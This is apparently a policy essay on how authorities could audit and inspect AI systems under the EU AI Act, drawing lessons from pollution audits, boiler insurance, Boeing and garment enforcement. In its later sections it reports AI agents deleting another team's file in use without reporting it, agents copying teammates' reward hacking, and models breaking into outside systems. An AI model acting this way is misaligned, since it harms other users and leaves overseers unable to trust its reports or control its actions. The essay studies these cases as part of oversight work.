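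Near the end, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules. There, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low readings. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report pollution below the limit.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, presumably because they faced the harshest penalties. So honest audits reduced pollution because a regulator was ready to act on them.

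Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the incentives were at fault rather than a few dishonest people. Higher pay alone would probably not have been enough. Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. Without checks, an auditor could still have made more money by inventing the numbers.

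The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, although the second year's results suggest that paying for accuracy helped. It also did nothing about the roughly 30% of plants in each group that filed no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule covered them. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

AI auditors would be harder to check than Gujarat's pollution auditors. A second engineer can measure the gas in the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading, but a supplier may have updated its recruitment software in that time. An employer would have to keep the old version, or at least its logs, so that a second auditor could check the first audit. Two honest auditors may also disagree about whether the person overseeing the software is competent.

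### How many re-checks the example authority would need

Suppose 100 audit firms share the 10,000 yearly audits equally, and each makes a profit of €100,000 a year. A firm that approves a deployer without doing the audit saves €3,000. If it is caught and permanently loses its licence, it loses about €900,000 in future profits, valuing each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's.

On these figures, the authority would need to re-check only one audit per firm each year. A single false report would have a 1% chance of a re-check. If the inspector recognised false reports half the time, the expected loss would be 0.01 × 0.5 × €900,000 = €4,500, which is more than the €3,000 saved. A hundred re-checks would be enough to deter false reports across 10,000 audits, because an auditor risks its whole business on every report rather than the single fine a deployer risks.

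No authority could realistically close a firm over one disputed report, however, because honest auditors make mistakes too. Suppose instead that it re-checks ten audits per firm and withdraws the licence if two or more turn out to be false. A firm that falsified 30% of its reports, about the rate in Gujarat, would have a 46% chance of losing its licence each year. An honest firm would have a 1.6% chance if 2% of its reports looked false by mistake. The dishonest firm would save €90,000 but could expect to lose about €410,000. A more cautious firm could still profit by falsifying about 3% of its reports, which the authority could probably tolerate.

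This takes 1,000 re-checks a year. If an inspector repeats only part of each audit, for example by drawing a fresh sample of log entries, a re-check might take two days. The re-checks would then take 2,000 days, less than a quarter of the inspectors' time, and leave enough for about 770 ordinary inspections. Copying Gujarat's 20% rate would double the re-checks to 2,000 and leave time for about 545 inspections.

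The authority would also have to collect the €1,000 a year from each deployer, pay the auditors from that money and assign them at random. It can only do this for deployers it knows about.

### Boiler insurers in Victorian Britain

An insurer seems a better private inspector than an auditor, because it loses money when something goes wrong. In Victorian Britain, insurers inspected steam boilers. By contemporary estimates, the country had about 100,000 boilers around 1870. About 50 exploded each year, killing some 70 people. Factory inspectors had no duty to examine boilers, and few would have known how.

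In the mid-1850s, Manchester manufacturers and engineers, including William Fairbairn and Joseph Whitworth, set up an association to prevent boiler explosions. Members paid a subscription, and the association's engineers examined their boilers and advised them on saving fuel. The association did not offer insurance at first, but commercial insurers soon did, and it lost members until it began to guarantee their boilers as well.

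Boiler insurers had good reason to find corroded plates before they burst. But a thorough examination meant stopping the engine, emptying the boiler and sending a man inside. Owners disliked this, and insurers had to pay for it. Lavington Fletcher, the Manchester association's chief engineer, complained that price competition tempted insurers to skimp on inspection.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year and the policy paid £500. If a thorough examination cost £1 and prevented every explosion, the insurer would spend £2,000 examining 2,000 boilers to avoid one £500 claim. The examinations would also save an average of 1.4 lives, but the insurer's accounts didn't include these, because the law rarely made employers compensate a dead worker's family.

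Insurers did inspect boilers, partly because owners wanted an engineer's advice with their policy. The association reported that inspected boilers exploded less often than others. That is likely true, but owners who paid for inspection were probably more careful to begin with. Many of the worst boilers belonged to small firms that bought neither inspection nor insurance.

Parliament gradually filled these gaps without hiring a large staff of boiler inspectors. From 1882 owners had to report every explosion to the Board of Trade, a government department, which could hold a public inquiry and make the people at fault pay for it. In 1901 Parliament required a competent person to examine every factory boiler at least once every fourteen months. Insurers' engineers did most of this work, and they still do much of it. The law set the minimum frequency of these examinations, so it no longer depended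 on what an explosion would cost the insurer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' own engineers do much of its checking. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX in the 2010s, just over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. Boeing chose and paid these employees.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without the pilots' input. It relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

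House committee investigators found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure while acting for the FAA.

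The FAA could hardly have certified the aircraft without Boeing's engineers, who understood it far better than the FAA's own engineers did. Delegation had also worked for decades while flying became very safe. The system was weak because an engineer's pay and promotion depended on the company whose schedule a bad finding would delay. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people who do this work and made it illegal for managers to pressure them, but Boeing still pays them.

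### Who checks AI systems under the EU Act

The EU has delegated even more of the checking of high-risk AI. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment software and most other stand-alone systems on the high-risk list, the provider does this itself. It reviews its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration of compliance, and attaches the CE mark also used on toys and kettles.

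The mark does not guarantee that anyone independent has tested the software for bias, though the supermarket chain might reasonably assume it does. A market surveillance official may be the first outsider to look at the provider's file, and that may happen years later or never.

Some AI systems need an outside check by a "notified body", a private organisation that a national authority has approved. These include certain biometric systems, if the provider has not fully followed the official technical standards, and AI in products that already need such a check, such as medical devices. The provider chooses the notified body and pays it. This arrangement can miss fraud. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years, although a German notified body had approved its quality system and visited regularly. The notified body announced its visits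 in advance, and the company hid the evidence before each one. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of the riskier medical devices at least once every five years.

### Proposals for independent AI audits

Many AI laws and bills have relied on companies to audit themselves or hire a consultant. Raji and colleagues argue that this repeats mistakes from other fields. One of their examples is HireVue, a seller of recruitment software, which hired a consultancy to audit its product and then controlled the release of the results. Companies can also make an audit seem independent when it was not. Clearview AI advertised its facial recognition as 100% accurate for every demographic group, citing a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group.

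Raji and colleagues propose that an audit system should settle in advance how it selects whom to audit, who appoints and pays the auditors, what they may see, what standards they apply, and what happens to their findings. In every older audit system they surveyed, auditors had some way to obtain confidential information, but outside auditors of AI generally had none. Without that access, an auditor can test a finished product from the outside but can't find out what the company already knew about its faults.

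Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market in regulation. Governments would set goals and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the goals. Unlike many governments, they would have the money to hire engineers. But companies would choose their regulator, and the easiest way to attract them is to be lenient. The government would therefore have to check whether each regulator's customers were meeting the goals. If the goals are vague, this is as hard as regulating the companies directly.

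Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It has focused on the companies that make the most advanced models, and it proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, outsiders test a system with limited time and access, as they often do now. At the highest, auditors would have continuous access and could detect deliberate deception by the company, making their findings strong enough to support an international treaty. AVERI develops standards and does not sell audits, so it has no incentive to please audit clients.

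The levels would help readers judge how much an audit could have found. A clean report after two weeks with a finished model is weak evidence about the company's unreleased models. But the levels don't give auditors access. AVERI hopes that investors, insurers and large customers will demand audits. California legislators removed a requirement for yearly independent audits from SB 53 before passing it.

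### Insurance for AI

Insurers have begun to cover AI failures. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla launched policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses from AI mistakes, such as a chatbot's wrong answer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, follows the boiler insurers' model closely. It has published a standard for AI agents, arranges audits against it and offers insurance to companies that pass. In late 2025, however, several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

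Insurers check only for losses they may have to pay for. Rejected job applicants seldom know that software discriminated against them, so they seldom sue. If one in a thousand employers with biased software faces a claim each year, and the average claim costs €300,000, the expected cost is €300 per employer a year. An insurer won't spend €5,000 on an audit to save €300, and will probably send a short questionnaire instead. Insurers will pay more attention to chatbots that promise customers refunds, because those customers know exactly what they have lost.

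Many AI losses may also occur together. Boilers exploded one at a time, so an insurer covering 10,000 boilers could predict its claims fairly well. If 10,000 employers use the same AI model, one faulty update could affect all of them at once. Insurers protect themselves against such losses with exclusions and a maximum payout. An insurer that would pay at most €50 million has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs €100 million or €10 billion.

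A government could make insurance compulsory, as it is for drivers, to cover the small firms that would never buy it voluntarily. This would help with accidents that produce visible victims and lawsuits. For insurance to help with discrimination, the government would have to either make it easier for victims to discover the harm and claim for it, or specify the checks itself, as Parliament did for boilers.

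### Evaluators inside AI companies

The deepest private checking of AI so far began in 2026, when two leading developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently inside large banks.

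Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay for the work. METR lives mainly on donations and earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, although it accepts a large amount of free use of their models. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' design, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

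METR soon disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. The company had said in an August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version that METR was allowed to read put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

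The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters when readers have been told to watch for 2. Nobody outside the company could have noticed it without seeing the confidential version.

METR also made its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the categories described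 in October. METR could freely state its main conclusions and list what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The last point seems the most serious. An evaluator funded by donations loses no fees by criticising a company, but it can lose its access. It is reassuring that METR published its disagreement anyway, but a finding that delayed a profitable model would be a harder test.

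Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture also has the older fault, since Anthropic pays Accenture to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said that the money should come from a common pool or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. Duflo and colleagues used a pool in Gujarat, and a few large developers could set one up in a month if they wanted to.

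OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose all four and agreed a separate task with each. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct training.

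Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail, which makes a comparison with Gujarat possible:

| | Gujarat's reformed audits | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Researchers, by lot | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | A central pool | METR's donors; Anthropic provides free use of its models | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |
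| Who may redact? | Nobody | Anthropic | OpenAI, for non-public information |
| Who may publish? | The auditor reports to the regulator | METR | Transluce, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which is a serious gap because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July included one that OpenAI had not released.

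Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire will publish some of its findings too, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

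In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the agreements fall well short of this. No assessor can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Restricting whom assessors may talk to is a real loss, since the people who knew about the simulator test at Boeing were employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the narrowed access might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion.

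### Could this reach thousands of deployers?

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly 140 person-days. It covered one main question at one company. The example authority's 40 inspectors could do about 63 such assessments a year if they did nothing else, so they would need nearly 800 years to assess all 50,000 deployers. Assessing them all in one year would take about 32,000 people, while METR lists 27 technical staff below its leadership.

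Inspecting the makers of advanced models looks much more feasible. One assessment a year at each of 30 companies would take about 4,200 days, a year's work for 19 people. Even assessing ten questions at each company would take fewer than 200 people. The EU could pay for this with a levy on the companies and let the AI Office assign the evaluators, so that no company could choose or dismiss its own.

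Deployers need a much shallower audit. An auditor at the supermarket chain has to calculate selection rates, sample some log entries and watch a recruiter at work, which takes days. Random assignment, a common pool and surprise re-checks would make the audit more trustworthy, and the example authority could afford them. More time at the chain would add little, because the people who might know why the software ranks women lower are employed by the supplier.

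## Reaching many deployers through a few suppliers

The company that wrote the supermarket chain's software can explain a fault in it and correct the fault for all its customers at once. In *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement*, the economist David Weil advised the US Wage and Hour Division, which enforces federal wage law, to find the few firms in this kind of position, whose decisions shape the behavior of many others, and put pressure on them. Weil called this strategic enforcement, and later ran the division.

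### Holding up shipments of clothing

His main example is the American clothing industry. A retailer orders dresses from a manufacturer, which designs them and usually pays small contractors to sew them. The contractors compete mainly on price, need little more than sewing machines and a rented room, and can close and reopen under another name before a fine arrives, so inspecting them one at a time achieves little.

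The law gives inspectors a better target by banning the interstate shipment of "hot goods", which are goods made in breach of minimum wage, overtime or child labour rules. The US Department of Labor (2024) explained in one case that the ban applies to anyone who holds the goods as well as to the employer. A contractor that underpays 30 workers by $30 a week saves $900 a week. If an inspector then holds up $200,000 worth of dresses that a retailer wants by Friday, the manufacturer may lose more than 200 times that amount.

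According to the US Department of Labor, the Wage and Hour Division swept the main garment districts in the 1990s and warned manufacturers about the ban. From 1996 it used the threat of stopping shipments to get manufacturers to sign agreements to monitor their contractors. The stricter kind of monitoring combined payroll checks with unannounced visits.

Weil measured the effect in *Public enforcement/private monitoring* and a companion paper, *Improving Labor Standards in the Apparel Industry*. He used a survey of randomly chosen contractors, so the data were not limited to workshops that had drawn complaints. He also allowed for other influences on compliance, such as a contractor's size and the skill its work required. Under strict monitoring, significantly fewer contractors broke the minimum wage law, and violations affected fewer workers and involved smaller sums.

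Monitoring was not assigned at random, so it may look more effective than it was. Manufacturers may have dropped their worst contractors when they agreed to monitoring, or agreed because their contractors already paid properly. The industry as a whole improved much less. In the department's random surveys of Southern California, the share of garment shops obeying federal wage law rose from 22% in 1994 to 39% in 1996, then fell to 33% in 2000. After 2009, investigators found violations in 89% of more than 1,600 cases there, according to the US Department of Labor. They chose many of those cases because they expected violations, so 89% overstates how common violations were, but the problem clearly persisted.

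One likely reason is that a manufacturer can monitor a contractor while paying it too little to obey the law. In 2016, with Weil by then in charge of the division, the department planned random audits of at least 100 Southern California clothing companies to check whether their prices covered legal wages, according to the law firm Buchalter Nemer (2016). It also kept using the older method. The US Department of Labor (2016) announced that a court had made the manufacturer YN Apparel pay $212,000 in back wages to 270 of its subcontractors' employees and hire an independent monitor. In the 2024 case, the clothing brand Beyond Yoga paid $582,317 in back wages, and an equal amount in damages, for its contractors' violations.

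### What an authority can check at the supplier

The supermarket chain's ranking software depends on three kinds of company: a model provider that trained the language model, a cloud host that rents out the computers the model runs on, and a software supplier that turned the model into a product for recruiters. The AI Act puts duties on the model provider, the software supplier and the supermarket chain, but none on a company merely for renting out computers. An authority can check some of these duties once for all customers, but others only where somebody uses the software.

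| Duty | Where to check it | Does one check cover every customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Model provider and software supplier | Yes |
| Tests of what the model can do | Model provider | Yes, until the model changes |
| Software that logs its decisions automatically | Software supplier | Yes, until an update |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | Supplier of the system that generates it | Yes, until an update |
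| Using the software for its intended purpose | Deployer | No |
| Competent human oversight | Deployer | No |
| Telling the people affected | Deployer | No |

The transparency rules show why the division is necessary. A shop that uses AI cameras to read customers' emotions and choose advertisements for them must put up a clear notice, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The camera's manufacturer can supply the notice, but someone has to visit the shop to check that it is up.

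Checking suppliers first saves a lot of time if a few of them dominate the market. Suppose ten companies supply 30,000 of the example authority's 50,000 deployers, and inspecting a supplier takes 44 working days, five times as long as an ordinary visit. All ten inspections would take 440 days, as long as visits to 50 deployers. An order to correct faulty software can also apply beyond one country. When a national authority restricts an AI system and notifies the others, they must restrict it too unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months. But if inspectors miss a fault at the supplier, thousands of employers keep using the faulty software with more confidence than before.

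National authorities can also ask the AI Office to request information from a model provider when they need it for their own supervision, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Software suppliers can complain to the Office if a model provider gives them inadequate documentation. They are better placed to complain than a rejected job applicant, because they know what they should have received and need it to build their product.

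The comparison with clothing is imperfect because a clothing manufacturer is its contractors' customer, whereas a software supplier's customers are the deployers it would have to police. Contractors obey the manufacturer because it can take its orders elsewhere, but deployers may leave a strict supplier for a more lenient rival. An authority would therefore have to make the same demand of all suppliers at the same time.

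But a software supplier, unlike a clothing manufacturer, can build the rule into the product. The software could prevent employers from deleting logs less than six months old, or from ranking anyone until they have named a person to oversee it. This takes the supplier a few days of programming, and nobody has to police the customers. Built-in rules are probably the only AI enforcement that most small employers will ever encounter.

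### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office has also started at the top of the supply chain. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he is well informed about the requests, but he is also paid by companies that worry about them. Some reports give later dates, which are when the Commission spoke about the requests. On 1 September it said it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Star.

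Reports disagree about how many companies received questions on safety. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, but only some of the most advanced developers had to answer questions about security. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) instead cites a spokesman as saying that the requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia concerned safety, security and training. Virkkunen's account is more likely to be right, because she was the official in charge and it fits Mätzler's account that providers of the most capable models got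 extra questions.

The security questions covered four subjects:

- how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it

The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. Choosing companies this way took little work, because anyone with a web browser can see that a summary is missing.

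In October Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms among the recipients, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). By then the Commission was asking about the break-in at Hugging Face and a similar case in which Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent questions about the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

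*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted a dispute over whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing models when the break-ins happened. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could argue instead that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. If the argument fails, the AI Office will have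 little power over models that a company uses only internally.

The letters take the Office very little effort compared with what they may bring in, but every answer is the company's own account. In November three campaign groups, including Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including the results of companies' own model tests and how much computing power they used.

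### Rules that software can check

Some rules are so easy to check that an authority hardly needs to choose whom to inspect. Providers must now put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. OpenAI, for example, uses Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin that is attached to the file, and SynthID, a watermark that puts a faint pattern in the content itself for detection software to recognise. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on marking and labelling.

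Testing the tools that make AI images works better than scanning websites for unmarked ones. An unmarked image on a website may be an ordinary photograph, or somebody may have removed the mark by taking a screenshot. If the authority generates 100 images with each of 200 products, it knows that all 20,000 should carry a mark, so every missing mark is evidence against the supplier. A computer can do nearly all the work, provided the suppliers hand over their detectors or agree on a common one.

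Scanning websites works better for chatbots, which must tell people they are dealing with AI. Suppose 5,000 of the example authority's deployers have a chatbot on their website, and 200 of these give no notice. A program opens each chatbot, starts a conversation and saves the result. If it flags all 200 but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 4,800, an official has 296 cases to review. At ten minutes each, this takes about 49 hours, or six working days, which is less time than one ordinary inspection takes. An official has to review the cases because the Act requires no notice where it is already obvious that the chatbot is AI.

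Privacy campaigners have tried something similar with cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors for permission to track them. In 2021 the Austrian group noyb used software to find unlawful banners and sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies. Within a month the companies had corrected 42% of the violations, even though noyb had no power to fine them. But 82% of the companies still had at least one violation, and noyb then filed 422 formal complaints.

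Cookie banners also show how a firm can comply with a rule and still defeat its purpose. The banners were meant to let people decide who may track them, but many sites offered a large "accept" button and a tiring series of menus for anyone who wanted to refuse, so most visitors accepted. Marks on AI output could fail in the same way. Even if a supplier marked every image correctly, readers would be no better informed if the websites displaying the images didn't show the marks.

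Human oversight is especially easy to fake. An authority could ask suppliers to add a "reviewed" button and then count clicks, which would be easy to check, but a busy recruiter would soon learn to click it 300 times in ten minutes. The log should therefore record when the recruiter opened each application and how often she changed the software's decision. A rate of one application every two seconds would then by itself be evidence of inadequate review, just as finding a girl at her machine after hours was evidence of a violation once mills had a fixed working day. A recruiter could still open each file and wait without reading it, so inspectors would have to visit some employers whose logs look perfect.

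### Where there is no supplier to press

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. An employer can run a copy on its own computers, and the developer will not know that the copy exists or that it is ranking job applicants. The developer cannot correct or withdraw that copy, and a user who knows some programming can often switch off the marking of its output. The Act also exempts most openly licensed models from the documentation duties, unless they are among the most capable.

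An employer that pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot is using a product its supplier never offered for hiring. If the employer gives a general tool a high-risk purpose in this way, the Act may treat the employer as the provider. This makes legal sense because nobody else chose that purpose, but it puts the heaviest duties on a firm that probably doesn't know it has any duties.

Suppliers outside the EU must obey the Act if they sell there or if somebody in the EU uses their system's output. Clearview's unpaid fines show that such a duty can be hard to enforce against a company with no European office or assets. The authority's best option, as with the ban on hot goods, is to act on the people who have the product. It can order European distributors to stop selling the software, and European employers are easier to reach than a developer on another continent. This works only if the foreign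 company wants European customers enough to correct its product for them.

Cloud hosts look like a way round some of these problems, because even a downloaded model has to run somewhere. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that the American government require hosts to verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power, and to report those who match a high-risk profile. Banks already check their customers in a similar way. Hosts already measure how much computing power each customer uses, because they bill by the hour of chip use. They can also cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip that has been sold.

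The scheme is aimed at companies that train advanced models, and Egan and Heim leave aside the use of finished models. It would not find the supermarket chain, because ranking 30,000 applications takes so little computing power that no sensible threshold would catch it, and no one could tell from the amount what it was used for.

A host or software supplier could learn the purpose only by reading what its customers send, which here means the CVs of 30,000 people who never agreed to that. Egan and Heim argue that their scheme requires no sacrifice of privacy, which is true only because it measures computing power and ignores content. An authority can get much of what it needs from less sensitive records. When it asks a software supplier for its customer list, it could also ask how many applicants each customer ranked and whether that customer had switched logging on. This information doesn't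 identify any applicant, and it would show inspectors which employers they most need to visit.

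## Model evaluations as a form of inspection

A supplier's records show how employers use its product. An authority can also test the product itself by giving the AI model a set of tasks and recording what it does. This kind of model evaluation suits a small staff because software can carry out most of it.

### How an evaluation works

In one test, Gray Swan, an AI security company, asks an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) to free up space in storage that several teams share, then checks whether it deletes something another team still needs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that was still in use and finished without reporting it.

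Evaluators can often run a test like this with an ordinary paid account, but some questions require more access. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it could not see their full reasoning.

The evaluators then write a scenario and run it several times, because a model may respond differently each time. Next they score the runs, which is easy in the storage test because the file is either there or gone. In other tests, a person or a program has to read the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. Finally, the authority compares the result with a threshold for action. It might order the provider to correct any agent that deletes other people's files in more than 2% of runs. The authority should set the threshold before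 it sees the results, or the provider will argue that whatever its model scored is acceptable.

An evaluator can repeat the same situation many times, whereas a Victorian inspector could not replay a mill's morning to see when a girl had started work. The evaluator can start 200 copies of a model from the same point, change one sentence of the instructions and run them all again. If each run costs €10, each round of 200 costs €2,000, less than half the cost of one visit by the example authority. Harder tests cost more. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests reasoning, put the cost of one model's run through its hardest test at $26,000.

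But evaluators choose the conditions of a test, while most of the AI Act's rules for deployers concern a system in use. No test of the language model can show whether the supermarket chain's recruiters open the applicants' files.

Tests can also leave out conditions that change how a model behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six advanced models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated. An authority that tested these models one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in a team.

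### How much the set-up matters

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 100% and 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into small games without explaining the rules or the goal. The model has to work them out by trying moves.

The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores below come from that page, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and ARC Prize's *Results*.

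| Model | Adapted set-up | Standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 81.2% |

The set-up even changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard set-up but loses narrowly on the adapted one. OpenAI had already found in July that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history tripled an earlier model's score, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

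The Next Web's headline goes too far in crediting the harness for the higher score, since the model still had to solve the games and ordinary customers can retain its reasoning too. To judge how dangerous a model could be in skilled hands, a regulator should use the score from the set-up that gets the most out of it, but when comparing suppliers it should use the same set-up for all of them.

A legal threshold therefore has to specify a set-up. Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra would be exempt on the standard set-up and covered on the adapted one. A customer could also raise a model's score above the threshold by changing the software around it, even if the provider released nothing new.

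Regulators often rely on scores that providers report themselves. Raji and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when assessing medical AI. These scores can change at short notice. Fortune (2026) found that a draft announcement gave GPT-6 Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published version gave 99.99%. OpenAI said it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. This is believable, but a regulator should still ask for the transcripts and rerun a sample of the tests.

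### What a common test shows

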